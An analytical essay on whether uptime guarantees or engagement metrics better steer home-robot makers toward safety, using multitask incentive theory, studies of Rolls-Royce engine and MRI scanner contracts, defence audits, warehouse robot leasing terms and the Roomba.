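# Reliability guarantees and engagement metrics as objectives for makers of home robots

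## What the two objectives measure and how they steer a maker

A home robot does physical work in a household or keeps someone there company. To judge how well the product is doing, its maker can borrow either of two measures from related industries. Suppliers of machines to businesses often guarantee a level of performance and pay when they miss it. Makers of consumer software track how often people use the product and whether they keep using it. The choice matters for safety because engineers' time is limited, and managers tend to assign it to work that will improve the company's chosen measure.

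Suppose two companies build the same kitchen robot, a wheeled machine with one arm that clears the table and loads the dishwasher. The first guarantees in writing that the robot will work for 99% of the agreed hours, and reduces the customer's bill in any month when it doesn't. The second offers no guarantee, charges a monthly subscription, and pays its staff a bonus that rises with the number of days a week families use the robot. If the arm jams, the first company may owe its customer money. The second owes nothing, but still has a reason to fix the arm because the family isn't using the robot while it's jammed. If the arm crushes a child's finger without malfunctioning, the injury doesn't immediately change the first company's bill or the second company's bonus pool.

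Bonuses of this sort also exist in practice. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reported that Facebook had until then based staff bonuses on six factors, including user growth and increased sharing by users.

### Promises of service and measures of use

The first company's promise is a service-level agreement, or SLA, a contract clause that sets a measurable level of performance and a remedy if the supplier misses it. Business Wales, a government advice service for firms, warns that a business without a thorough SLA with its IT supplier will have little recourse when the supplier fails to respond. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises clients to choose a few objective service levels over dozens of minor ones because a long list can distract a supplier from the work that matters, which implies that suppliers focus on what the contract measures.

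Most SLAs for machines and software are based on uptime, the share of agreed operating hours in which the product is available for work. Google (2025) promises customers of Workspace, its package of email, calendar and document software, at least 99.9% uptime in every calendar month. In a 30-day month, that allows 43 minutes of downtime. If uptime falls below the promised level, the customer can claim a service credit, which is a reduction in the bill or, for some Workspace customers, extra days at the end of the term. The credit is three days of service for uptime below 99.9%, seven days below 99% and a maximum of fifteen days below 95%. The customer must request it within thirty days, and it is the only remedy for missing the promised level. A firm that loses its email for a full day in a 30-day month, which brings uptime down to 96.7%, can therefore claim a week of free service but no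 compensation for lost business.

A warranty is a weaker and more familiar promise, under which the maker must repair, replace or refund a product that proves defective within a set time. If the kitchen robot breaks and spends three weeks in a repair centre, a maker that repairs it for free has honoured an ordinary warranty, but the same three weeks would be a serious failure under an SLA.

The second company steers by an engagement metric, a measure of use such as interactions per day or minutes per week. In 2010, three Google researchers, Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, published a still useful account of these measures, *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*. It recommends averages per user over totals, since a total can rise merely because more people have signed up. For Gmail, the team chose the percentage of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week. That figure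 strongly predicted retention, the share of customers who keep using or paying for a product after a given time, so the team could use it as an early sign of retention. The paper also notes that engagement may mean little for software people use because their job requires it. The same would apply to a warehouse robot, since the workers don't choose whether to use it.

Usage is an ambiguous signal even for consumer products. Rodden and colleagues pointed out that page views can rise because a feature is popular or because a confusing layout makes people click around looking for a way out. Similarly, a kitchen robot that needs three commands to put away one plate would record three interactions, and someone reading the dashboard carelessly would count them as success.

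Targets for use can be specific. The Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* describes internal "milestones" that a plaintiff's lawyer showed to jurors, with daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Instagram's owner, Meta, disputed the lawyer's claims about them. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reported a separate deposition in which Zuckerberg agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said the company had worked to other metrics since about 2017. Both accounts could be true, since a company can forecast minutes of use without making them a target, though forecasting them this precisely means at least tracking them.

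### A reliable machine can be dangerous

The first company promises reliability, which is how consistently a machine does its job without failing. That is different from safety, which is freedom from unacceptable harm to people's bodies, minds or privacy. *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson's textbook on accident prevention, treats confusing the two as one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering. In Leveson's plainest example, a chemical plant makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. In another, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a burst of spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. As its specification required, the software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed even though no part of it had failed.

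A home robot that carries a pan of boiling water across the kitchen at the same brisk speed every evening, whether or not a toddler is on the floor, is reliable but unsafe. A robot that freezes whenever anyone comes within two metres is safe in most respects but useless as a helper in a family kitchen, where someone is nearly always that close.

The second robot shows where the two properties conflict. Leveson notes that designers often have to choose between retreating to a safe state and continuing the task at a higher risk of an accident. If an uptime clause counts protective stops as downtime, the maker loses money each time the robot stops as a precaution, and its engineers have a reason to make it stop less readily. The parties can avoid this by excluding protective stops from the definition of downtime, but a maker could then label ordinary breakdowns as protective stops.

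Organisations can go wrong in the same way. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that employees may compromise safety while consistently meeting every other goal. They mention that before the loss of Columbia, NASA gave its Space Shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to the date of the next milestone, while management maintained that safety came first.

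### Effort goes where the pay is

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. Economists call the person who wants work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. Earlier economists modeled an agent with one task and asked how strongly to reward it. Holmström and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Their leading example was a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. A bonus for scores makes the teacher work harder at what the test covers, but spend less effort on encouraging curiosity and clear speech, which the test doesn't measure.

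In the model, the agent spreads effort over the tasks, and each unit of effort has a personal cost. The principal sees only noisy measurements of some tasks and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. When all tasks draw on the same pool of attention, a unit of effort costs the same on any task, so a task that pays less per unit than another gets no effort. Pay therefore makes people work harder and also leads them to neglect the tasks that pay less.

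A small calculation shows the pull. It softens the all-or-nothing result by assuming that each further unit of effort on a task brings in less than the one before. A robot maker has 10 units of engineering effort. It puts x units into preventing failures and the remaining 10 − x into raising use, and it earns

a√x + b√(10 − x)

where a is the strength of its reward for preventing failures and b the strength of its reward for use. Earnings peak where moving a sliver of effort from one task to the other gains nothing, which is where a/√x = b/√(10 − x). Solving for x gives

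x = 10a² / (a² + b²).

The company with the SLA might have a = 3 and b = 1, which makes x 9. The company with the engagement bonus might have a = 1 and b = 3, which makes x 1. The formula squares the rewards, so a threefold difference in reward becomes a ninefold difference in effort, even if the two companies have the same engineers and tools. These numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't depend on their exact size.

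The maker can also do safety work that nobody pays for, such as padding the arm or testing how the robot behaves around a crawling baby. Every unit given to this work is taken from a task that earns something. With rewards of 3 and 1, the most the maker can earn from 10 units is 10. If it gives one unit to safety and divides the other nine as well as possible, it earns about 9.5. A maker that cares only about earnings will therefore give safety nothing, whether it has the SLA or the bonus.

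A maker puts effort into safety when it helps one of the rewarded tasks. A better obstacle sensor may prevent breakdowns by protecting the robot's joints, or a gentler arm may keep nervous owners from giving up on the machine. Suppose z units of safety work earn the maker c√z in this way. Each task's share of effort then depends on the square of its reward, as the table shows.

| Reward for preventing failures (a) | Reward for use (b) | Indirect return on safety (c) | Effort on failures | Effort on use | Effort on safety |
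|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

So the dispute over which objective is better for safety is largely about c, specifically whether safety work feeds back into uptime more or less strongly than into use. Damages and fines also raise c for both kinds of firm.

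One objection is that people do unpaid work all the time, and most engineers don't want to hurt children. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. In their model, the agent enjoys working up to a point and, on a fixed wage, will divide that effort however the principal prefers. But once one task carries a reward, the agent shifts attention to it. On this view, a maker with no sharp target might take more care than one with a strong target for something else, such as uptime.

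They also describe remedies that leave the pay rate for safety at zero. The principal can restrict the competing activity, which for a robot maker might mean a rule that no feature ships before a safety review. Or it can assign the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and pay no commission for the unmeasurable one.

Splitting the jobs may not be enough if the company still decides what to ship by the first group's metrics. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports George Volichenko's testimony in a trial that four American states brought against Meta. Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's mental well-being team while at Meta in 2022 and 2023. Instagram had a feature that prompted people to take a break after long scrolling. His team wanted it switched on automatically for younger teenagers, because far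 more people use a feature that is on by default than one they must turn on themselves. Management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko said, meaning the metrics for how long and how often people used the product.

This is a very direct example of engagement winning out over safety that brings in no direct revenue, but it should be discounted somewhat. It is one former employee's account, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's safety record at the same trial. Meta did make the prompt the default for teenagers after it launched separate teen accounts in 2024. A break prompt also works by reducing use, so it conflicts directly with the engagement metric, whereas padding on a robot's arm need not reduce use at all. Volichenko also said he was told the team existed mainly to protect Meta in coming lawsuits. If so, legal risk gave Meta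 an indirect financial reason to invest in safety, which was enough to fund a team but not enough for it to win the argument over the prompt.

In February 2019 Facebook rewrote its bonus formula to include progress on misinformation, hate speech and other social problems. By then, Lev-Ram reported, it had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security, up from 10,000 a couple of years earlier, so most of that growth came before the new formula. Pressure from regulators, advocacy groups and the public seems to have driven it instead. Progress on the new factors was also hard to measure. Facebook set no weights for them, and its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said there was no easy formula for judging progress.

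### More use, more hours in which to get hurt

Engagement has a second connection to safety, and it needs no theory of pay. The number of injuries to expect from a fleet of robots is

expected injuries = injury rate × exposure

where exposure means the hours people spend near a working robot that could harm them. Take an invented rate of one injury per 100,000 hours and a fleet of 10,000 home robots. If people are near each robot for an hour a day while it works, exposure comes to 3.65 million hours a year and the maker should expect about 37 injuries. At three hours a day it should expect about 110. Even if the maker halves the rate in the meantime, the total is 55, and half as many again get hurt as before. The company could truthfully advertise that its robot had become twice as safe per hour.

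The accident rate is still the right figure for comparing two machines. Dulac and colleagues insist on accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time, and they observe that landing on an aircraft carrier, a favourite example of a "high reliability" operation, has a relatively high accident rate by that measure. But the number of accidents also depends on exposure, which a maker that is paid for use has a reason to increase, even when the rate is low. An uptime promise can add exposure too. It adds less if the extra hours fall when nobody is in the room, and a firm that earns nothing from interaction has no reason to want someone there.

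A defender of engagement metrics would reply that people stop using a robot that fails or frightens them, and that subscribers can leave every month. Rodden and colleagues took it as obvious that a web product with frequent outages is unlikely to attract users, and there is no reason to expect people to be more patient with a robot that drops plates. A maker that wants daily use must therefore make its robot fairly reliable, with or without an SLA. In the calculation, some of the effort counted as "use" also goes toward reducing failures, so the gap between 9 units and 1 overstates how differently the two firms would behave.

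This reply is persuasive for reliability, but for safety it depends on how common and how visible the harm is. At one injury per 100,000 hours, a household with an hour's exposure a day would have an injury about once every 274 years on average. In the fleet of 10,000, even if the 37 injuries all happened in different households and each of those households cancelled the same day, retention would drop by less than half a percentage point, which a price change or a bad software update could easily hide. An arm that jams every week annoys all 10,000 households, so a maker guided by usage numbers would fix the jam first and perhaps never address the finger injuries. Press coverage could change that if one injury scares off thousands of owners who were not hurt.

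Some harms don't drive owners away. An owner who never learns that a stranger has seen footage of the bedroom has no reason to cancel. A lonely owner who comes to depend on a talking robot will look like an excellent customer in the company's data.

Uptime is no better as a measure of rare injuries. If the first company used Google's table of credits, it would owe a week's fee for a robot that an accident put out of action for a day, but nothing if the robot kept working after the accident.

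### Households seldom had an SLA to lose

For the most part, robot makers never gave families reliability guarantees that they could later drop in favour of engagement. *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains* (Kim, Cohen and Netessine, 2007) studies contracts that tie a supplier's pay to the working time of aircraft and other complex equipment, and contrasts them with the warranties that buyers of electronics and cars get for a fixed payment. A warehouse operator can negotiate an uptime clause for its robots, but the buyer of a home humanoid takes the maker's standard terms of sale.

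The building trade has the same divide. Holmstrom and Milgrom found it puzzling that home remodelling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and miserable to live with, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Their explanation is that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner wants courtesy and attention to detail, which no contract can measure, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to neglect both. In their model the homeowner does best with a flat fee, even when the builder is happy to bear risk. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the plans and each change would void the deadline. Both explanations apply readily to robots, because a family wants gentleness and tact from a kitchen robot, and the kitchen changes from day to day.

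A family without a service-level agreement is therefore not necessarily worse off. But the flat fee protects the homeowner only because the builder has no other incentive competing for their attention. A robot maker that charges a flat subscription but pays its staff according to how much the robot is used each day creates a competing incentive, and the family has no contract clause to counter it.

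Makers thus change from one objective to the other mostly when they move from business customers to consumers, and many other things change at the same time. Warehouse operators train the people who work near robots and can keep everyone else out, whereas homes have stairs, pets and visitors. If home robots turn out to hurt people more often than warehouse robots, the maker's objective would be one of several possible causes. The best evidence would come from a company that sold the same robot to the same kind of customer, first under an uptime guarantee and then under a usage target, but few firms have made that switch in a way outsiders could observe.

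## Aircraft engines and warehouse robots: paying for machines that work

The closest published comparison comes from jet engines. Rolls-Royce sells maintenance for the same engines under two kinds of contract. Under repair billing, the airline pays for parts and labour whenever an engine needs work. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays a fee for every hour its aircraft fly, and Rolls-Royce pays for repairs. Rolls-Royce therefore earns money from a broken engine under repair billing, but under a performance-based contract it pays for the repair and loses hourly fees.

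Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, used five years of Rolls-Royce's records, from July 2002 to July 2007, to find out which contract went with more reliable engines. The records list each occasion on which an engine came off an aircraft and went to a workshop. Some of these removals were planned, for scheduled maintenance. Others followed a failure, and the researchers measured reliability by these unplanned removals alone:

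flying hours between failures = hours flown in the period ÷ number of unplanned removals

Reliability is measured as hours flown divided by the number of failures, so an engine that flew 7,000 hours and failed twice scores 3,500. Airlines dread unplanned removals because the repair takes several weeks on average and a grounded wide-body aircraft can cost its owner hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. The data covered 763 engines, about 79% of them on hourly contracts. The main analysis uses the 305 engines, belonging to 48 customers, that had at least one unplanned removal.

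### Why the answer wasn't obvious

The hourly contract might lead to better engines because a supplier paid by the flying hour loses money when an engine fails. A supplier that bills for repairs profits from failures, since spare parts carry high margins. But there are also reasonable arguments that the hourly contract would make no difference, or even make engines worse. The supplier could increase flying hours by stocking more spare parts or speeding up repairs and let the engines fail as often as before, which is the multitask problem again. It might already do its best under both contracts, because failures damage its reputation and regulators watch airlines closely. The hourly fee also insures the airline against repair costs, which gives it less reason to treat engines gently.

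The insurance also affects who signs up. Airlines that expect to work their engines hard gain most from a contract that covers repairs. In an invented example, a lightly used engine runs 7,000 hours between failures under repair billing, a heavily used one runs 5,000, and the hourly contract adds 2,000 hours to either. If the airline with light use picks repair billing and the one with heavy use picks the hourly contract, both engines run 7,000 hours between failures, and anyone comparing them would wrongly conclude that the contract has no effect.

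The Rolls-Royce data show a similar pattern. Engines on hourly contracts averaged 6,575 hours between failures, against 6,016 for engines billed by the repair. In an ordinary regression that controls for the engine's age, its planned maintenance, the airline's fleet and similar factors, the gap shrinks to 30 hours, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Guajardo and colleagues therefore estimated two equations. One predicts each engine's contract from the size of the airline's fleet, the number of engine models in it, whether the airline is American and how long ago the engine model came out. Airlines with large fleets were more likely to choose the hourly contract. The predictions yield a correction term for every engine, which is largest where the airline chose against the odds. If a small airline that seemed bound for repair billing signs an hourly contract instead, it probably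 has a reason that the data don't show, such as a punishing schedule. The other equation then explains reliability. In simplified form, it is

hours between failures = δ × contract + effects of engine and airline + correction for unseen reasons

where "contract" is 1 for an hourly contract and 0 for repair billing, so δ is the number of hours that the hourly contract adds.

With the correction, δ is 2,525 flying hours. The unobserved reasons for choosing an hourly contract were associated with lower reliability, as the insurance argument predicts. Across several versions of the model, the gain ranged from about 1,650 to 2,520 hours, which the paper summarises as 25–40% higher reliability under performance-based contracts. That range reflects only changes in the model. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with a 95% confidence interval around the main estimate of 882 to 4,168 hours, or about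 15% to 70% of the repair-billed average.

The correction also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen factors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. To separate a contract's effect from the reasons for choosing it, economists usually look for a variable that affects the choice but not the outcome. This study has none, because everything that predicts the contract also appears in the equation for reliability. The model can therefore separate the two only by assuming the bell curve. The result held under several definitions of reliability, and a different method applied to all 763 engines gave much the same answer. Among the 56 engines with two or more failures, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect is believable, but it would be rash to use the 25–40% estimate in a forecast for another machine.

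### How the contract may have worked

Two mechanisms fit the data. Engines on hourly contracts had more planned maintenance, and engines with more planned maintenance failed less. Over the five years, they averaged 0.56 planned removals each, compared with 0.35 for repair-billed engines. But holding planned maintenance constant only reduces the estimated effect from 2,968 hours to 2,525, so Rolls-Royce probably also did better work on each visit, for instance by looking harder for defects or replacing parts before they failed. The records can't confirm this because they show when an engine went into the workshop but not what the mechanics did there.

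The study didn't count accidents or injuries, but reliability and safety overlap far more in aviation than in a kitchen. A kitchen robot can crush a finger without malfunctioning, and aircraft engines have no real equivalent of that. When a Rolls-Royce engine blew out in mid-air on a Qantas aircraft in 2010, the share prices of both companies fell by roughly 10% over the following days and weeks, Guajardo and colleagues note. The US aviation regulator also prescribes a schedule of planned maintenance, which leaves airlines only some discretion over timing. An engine maker that improves reliability to earn its hourly fee is therefore likely to improve safety too, beyond the legal minimum.

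The hourly fee is also a payment for use. Rolls-Royce earns more when aircraft fly more, just as a maker with a usage target does better when a family uses its robot more. But airlines decide how many flights to run, and about the only way an engine maker can increase flying hours is to keep the engines working. The maker of a home robot can also increase use by programming it to start conversations or send reminders. Payment by use is therefore a good reward for reliability only when the supplier has few other ways to raise use.

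### Scanners that failed more under full cover

*Contracting in Medical Equipment Maintenance Services* (Chan, de Véricourt and Besbes, 2018) found the opposite for 712 hospital MRI and CT scanners that one manufacturer sold between 2008 and 2012. Every scanner began with a standard warranty, usually for a year, after which the hospital chose a plan. About 74% chose full protection, a fixed annual fee that covers all repairs, and 21% chose a basic plan and paid for repairs as they arose. Since every hospital had the same incentives during the warranty, the researchers could match scanners that had performed similarly in that period and compare how they diverged afterwards.

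Scanners under full protection failed 33% more often than matched scanners on the basic plan, and their spare parts cost 125% more. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the warranty had ended three or six months early, and found no significant difference between the groups. This design is more convincing than the engine study's because it follows the same machines before and after their contracts change.

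The likely explanation is that hospitals took less care of scanners they no longer paid to repair. Chan and colleagues inferred this by elimination, since they found no sign in smaller samples that full protection led hospitals to scan more patients or report more trivial faults. Also surprisingly, the manufacturer made 55% more site visits per reported failure under full protection, even though it bore the full cost of repairs, perhaps to show hospitals that the plan was worth its price.

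The two studies can both be right because the contracts differ. Under full protection, the supplier pays for repairs but isn't paid for working hours, so an idle scanner costs it nothing beyond the repair. A household subscription that includes repairs looks more like the scanner plan than like Rolls-Royce's hourly fee. If families are careless with a robot they don't pay to fix, it might break more often under such a plan even if the maker's engineers work just as hard.

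### Two decades of defence audits

The US Department of Defense made performance-based contracts its preferred way of supporting weapons in 2001, and auditors have had trouble finding the benefits since. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interviewed 14 private companies for a 2004 review. Seven used such contracts, but for components such as engines, wheels and brakes, not whole machines. In 2005 GAO looked at 15 weapons programmes and found that their offices couldn't demonstrate savings or better performance. According to Government Executive's *GAO: Contracting vehicle fails to show savings* (2005), only one office had checked its results after signing, and it found no savings. The others said they lacked reliable data and had to rely on what contractors gave them.

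GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2008) covered 29 programmes. A few showed some reduction in costs, but the only two systems that the military supported under both kinds of contract cost more under the performance-based one. British officials reported better results from their own contracts, which ran much longer and let the ministry see the contractor's accounts.

Most of these reviews were about cost rather than whether the machines broke down less. Guajardo and colleagues cite a 2009 Defense Department study of more than 30 programmes, which reported wide agreement that performance-based contracts made equipment more available but found their effect on reliability less clear. A contractor with plenty of spare parts can keep a fleet available even if its parts fail as often as before. The researchers also cite a 2008 aerospace survey in which 33% of respondents said they had evidence of better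 performance or lower cost, 36% said they had none and 31% said it was too early to tell.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) examined the Pentagon's June 2024 contract with Lockheed Martin to support the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed makes. The contract left out the most important measure, how many aircraft were ready to fly. Several earlier contracts had tied part of Lockheed's fee to that number, but this one used a measure of how well the parts held at each base met demand. By July 2025 the Pentagon had paid $1.7 billion without any deduction, although readiness was below the armed services' minimums. F-35 availability averaged 50% in fiscal 2024, Military Times (2025) reported.

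Officials in the F-35 programme defended the omission. They argued that shipping or maintenance delays can ground an aircraft through no fault of Lockheed's, and that the government can't penalise a company for events outside its control. The objection is fair, and a robot maker could raise it too, since blocked aisles and bad wireless networks also stop robots. But the contract didn't pay for readiness, so the F-35's low readiness is poor evidence of whether performance-based contracting works.

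Programme rules call for an initial response within 12 hours when someone reports a problem that could cause death or serious injury. The audit also found that the contract didn't include this deadline, so Lockheed had no obligation to meet it. A government agency did inspect all safety-critical parts.

### A guarantee as evidence about a new machine

Buyers have a further reason to hesitate when a machine is new. *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* (Bakshi, Kim and Savva, 2015) starts from a finding in GAO's 2004 work that buyers were often willing to sign performance-based contracts for mature technology, but not for new products, which had no public record of reliability. The maker of a new product knows more than the buyer about how often it will fail. The paper uses a mathematical model to test whether the maker can prove its product's reliability through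 the contract it offers.

Suppose two makers offer a warehouse a fleet of new robots. The good maker's fleet will be down for 100 hours a month and the bad maker's for 500, but the buyer can't tell which is which. The good maker offers to pay $10 for every hour of downtime in return for an extra $3,000 a month. It expects to pay $1,000 in penalties, which leaves it $2,000 ahead. If the bad maker made the same offer, it would pay $5,000 and lose $2,000. Since the bad maker therefore won't copy the offer, the buyer can infer that the robots that come with it are good.

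Spare robots can let a bad maker copy a good maker's offer. Suppose a spare costs $300 a month to keep, and four spares would cut the bad maker's downtime to 100 hours. If the buyer can't check how many spares a maker keeps, the bad maker can make the same offer, pay $1,000 in penalties and $1,200 for spares, and still come out $800 ahead. The good maker can prevent this by raising the penalty to $25 an hour. It then keeps $500 of the extra fee, while the bad maker would lose $700. But at $25 an hour, the good maker also gains by keeping a spare that prevents only 20 hours of downtime, since it saves $500 in penalties for $300. If an hour of downtime costs the buyer $10, that spare prevents only $200 of losses, which is less than it costs to keep.

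Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern in general form. When the buyer can't verify how many spares the maker holds, a maker with a performance-based contract holds too many in order to convince the buyer that its product is reliable, while a maker that bills for repairs holds too few. When the buyer can verify the stock, the maker can signal reliability without waste under either contract, but the maker prefers the performance-based one and the buyer prefers repair billing. Sharing a pool of spares among several buyers saves money but makes it harder to signal reliability.

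A generous uptime guarantee on a new robot is therefore some evidence that it won't break down much, and a consumer warranty can be similar evidence. The guarantee is very weak evidence of safety, because a maker whose robots never break down but sometimes run into people can offer it with little risk of having to pay out.

### Robots by the month

Several makers of warehouse robots rent them out for a regular fee that includes maintenance, an arrangement the industry calls robots-as-a-service. The makers' web pages show what terms they offer, but these pages are advertising and poor evidence of how well the robots work.

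Brightpick, whose robots pick orders in warehouses, charges $1,900 to $2,200 per robot a month, plus an upfront fee of $1,000 per robot, with a minimum of $70,000. The monthly fee covers software, preventive maintenance, on-site servicing and round-the-clock remote support, and the shortest contract is three years. Brightpick also guarantees uptime and throughput (the amount of work done in a given time), but it gives no standard figures because it tailors the guarantees to each site.

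In November 2023, Vecna Robotics, which makes self-driving forklifts and pallet trucks, announced a guarantee that lets the customer define success, for example by throughput, tasks completed or uptime. Its chief executive, Craig Malloy, presented this as an alternative to a standard service-level agreement. If the robots fall short, the customer can change the contract or return them. Vecna mentioned no service credit in the announcement, so the customer's main leverage is the threat to leave, which a household with a cancellable subscription also has.

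Locus Robotics uses weaker language. *Legal Considerations for Robots-as-a-Service (RaaS) in Warehousing*, by its chief legal officer (Collins, 2025), describes "target" uptime and "target" times for responding to and resolving incidents, with no figures and no credit for missing them. Without a remedy, these targets aren't an SLA in the full sense. Customers commit to at least three years, pay in advance, and must provide trained technicians to replace worn wheels and batteries. Locus licenses its robots by site regardless of how much the customer uses them, so it has no direct financial interest in heavier use.

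Some business customers get no uptime promise. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the company will repair or replace a defective Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, but the customer generally keeps paying rent in the meantime. Either side can end the lease if the company hasn't repaired or replaced the robot within thirty days.

Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements*, a law firm's checklist from June 2026, is written for warehouse operators and the companies whose goods they store. On service levels, it recommends asking about uptime commitments, response and resolution times for outages, and maintenance windows, the agreed periods when the system may be out of service. None of these three questions covers robots that stop for safety. The checklist also recommends settling who is responsible for a robot's errors and whether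 a software failure counts as an event beyond the operator's control. Copperberg, a trade site on field service, adds that an uptime agreement has to specify which events don't count as downtime and whose data will be used to settle disputes.

### When is a stopped robot "down"?

A warehouse rents twenty robots for $40,000 a month, which at $2,000 each falls within Brightpick's range. They run 16 hours a day for 30 days, or 9,600 robot-hours in all. The maker promises 98% uptime and credits the customer 5% of the monthly fee for each full percentage point it misses. In one month the robots are down for 300 hours, so uptime is

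(9,600 − 300) ÷ 9,600 = 96.9%.

The maker has missed its promise by slightly more than one point and owes $2,000.

Suppose 150 of those hours were safety stops, in which a robot halted because its sensors detected someone too close. If the contract doesn't count safety stops as downtime, only the other 150 hours count, so uptime is 98.4% and the maker owes nothing, even though the robots behaved identically.

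If safety stops do count as downtime, the maker can save $2,000 by slightly reducing the time they take. The credit applies only to full points, so the maker owes nothing once uptime rises above 97%, which leaves fewer than 288 hours of downtime. To get there, it has to recover just over 12 hours. If the average safety stop lasts 30 seconds, 150 hours amounts to 18,000 stops a month, or 30 a day for each robot. Restarting 2.5 seconds sooner after each stop would recover 12.5 hours and eliminate the credit. An engineer might be able to do that by changing one number in the software, and the people working around the robots might not notice.

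| What happens in the month | Hours that count as downtime | Uptime | Credit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stops count | 300 | 96.9% | $2,000 |
| Safety stops don't count | 150 | 98.4% | $0 |
| Safety stops count, and each is 2.5 seconds shorter | 287.5 | 97.0% | $0 |
| Safety stops count, and the robots spend twice as long in them | 450 | 95.3% | $4,000 |

The last row is the most worrying because a maker that responds to a near miss by making its robots more cautious could double its penalty. In the terms of the multitask model, this contract gives caution a negative return. The maker could reduce safety stops in a good way, such as by fitting a sensor that no longer mistakes a hanging strap for a person, but that would cost more than shortening the wait and reduce its credits by the same amount.

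Leaving safety stops out of the calculation removes that pressure. To keep the maker from passing off breakdowns as safety stops, the customer could ask for a record of what triggered each stop, which again raises the question of whose data counts. The exclusion does little good if the contract also guarantees throughput, because a robot waiting for someone to pass isn't moving boxes. A throughput guarantee also rewards faster driving.

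The calculation shows that a maker has a $2,000 incentive, but it isn't evidence that any company has acted on it. A serious injury could cost the maker far more than a month's credit and might lose it the customer. But a given site may never have a serious injury, while the credit can come due every month. A maker that runs the same software at many sites can also avoid many credits with one change.

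### What a household can't do

A business can deal with much of this by bargaining. Its lawyers can exclude safety stops from the definition of downtime before signing, and a large customer can take its order elsewhere. In the engine study, the typical aircraft operator on an hourly contract had a dozen engines registered with Rolls-Royce. A family that buys one robot has far less bargaining power.

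Businesses can also measure what they get. Airlines already log their flying hours, and a warehouse can count the boxes it ships. A household would struggle to tell whether the maker had kept its promise. If the robot must be available for an hour every evening, 98% uptime allows 36 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a single missed evening lowers uptime to 96.7%. One bad evening could be bad luck or the start of a serious fault, and the maker would probably hold the detailed record of what happened. If the family paid $200 a month, a 5% credit would be $10, which many people wouldn't bother to claim.

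The maker could pay such credits automatically. Paying $10 a month to each of 10,000 households would cost $100,000 a month, enough for a manager to notice, so an uptime promise to households might still push a maker to build a more reliable robot. But it would also bring the safety-stop problem into homes, where people are near the robot much of the time and nobody is employed to notice when it begins restarting too soon.

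Supervision may be the hardest part to reproduce. A business that leases Spot must carry insurance and let only adequately trained people operate the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) state that Spot is "not intended for in-home use", or for use near children or others who may not appreciate its hazards, except as its documentation provides. "Unstructured" use in a home voids the warranty and ends the software licence, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. These terms protect the company from lawsuits as well as people from the robot, so they don't measure how dangerous Spot would be in a home, but they do show that a company with a working commercial robot was unwilling to extend its ordinary terms to unstructured home use. The buyer also acknowledges that Spot, which balances as it moves, may fall from time to time, and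 that such falls aren't defects. Parents often can't keep a toddler clear of a robot that sometimes falls, the way a plant manager can keep people clear of one at work.

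## Roomba: a household robot sold to do one job

Robot vacuums have worked around toddlers for more than twenty years, without a plant manager to keep people away from them. They are low, light and slow, so a collision rarely hurts anyone. iRobot, a Massachusetts company, launched the Roomba in 2002 and has sold more than 50 million home robots, according to the *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2025), a sworn statement by the company's chief financial officer. Buyers got a warranty but no promise of uptime. The Roomba is therefore a mass-market test of whether ordinary consumer pressure can keep a household robot reliable, and whether that pressure also improves safety.

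### What a bad robot costs its maker

An owner can judge a robot vacuum by looking at the floor. If the robot leaves crumbs or keeps getting stuck under the sofa, the owner can return it, post a bad review, claim on the warranty or buy another brand next time. All of these cost the maker money, though a lost repeat purchase may take years to affect sales.

Retailers add to the pressure because they can cut their orders by far more than any family could. Large retailers accounted for about 63% of iRobot's $682 million revenue in 2024, and Amazon for roughly a third of that. Shoppers on Amazon can easily compare a Roomba's reviews with those of its rivals.

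iRobot also had some interest in how much people used their robots. It sells bags, filters, brushes and mop pads, which wear out faster in a busy robot. It even tried a subscription, iRobot Select, which gave members free accessories and the right to a new robot after 36 months. The company has closed it to newcomers, and Wong counted only about 23,000 remaining members. But nobody runs a vacuum for company. Like an engine maker paid by the flying hour, iRobot has few ways to increase use other than making a machine that works.

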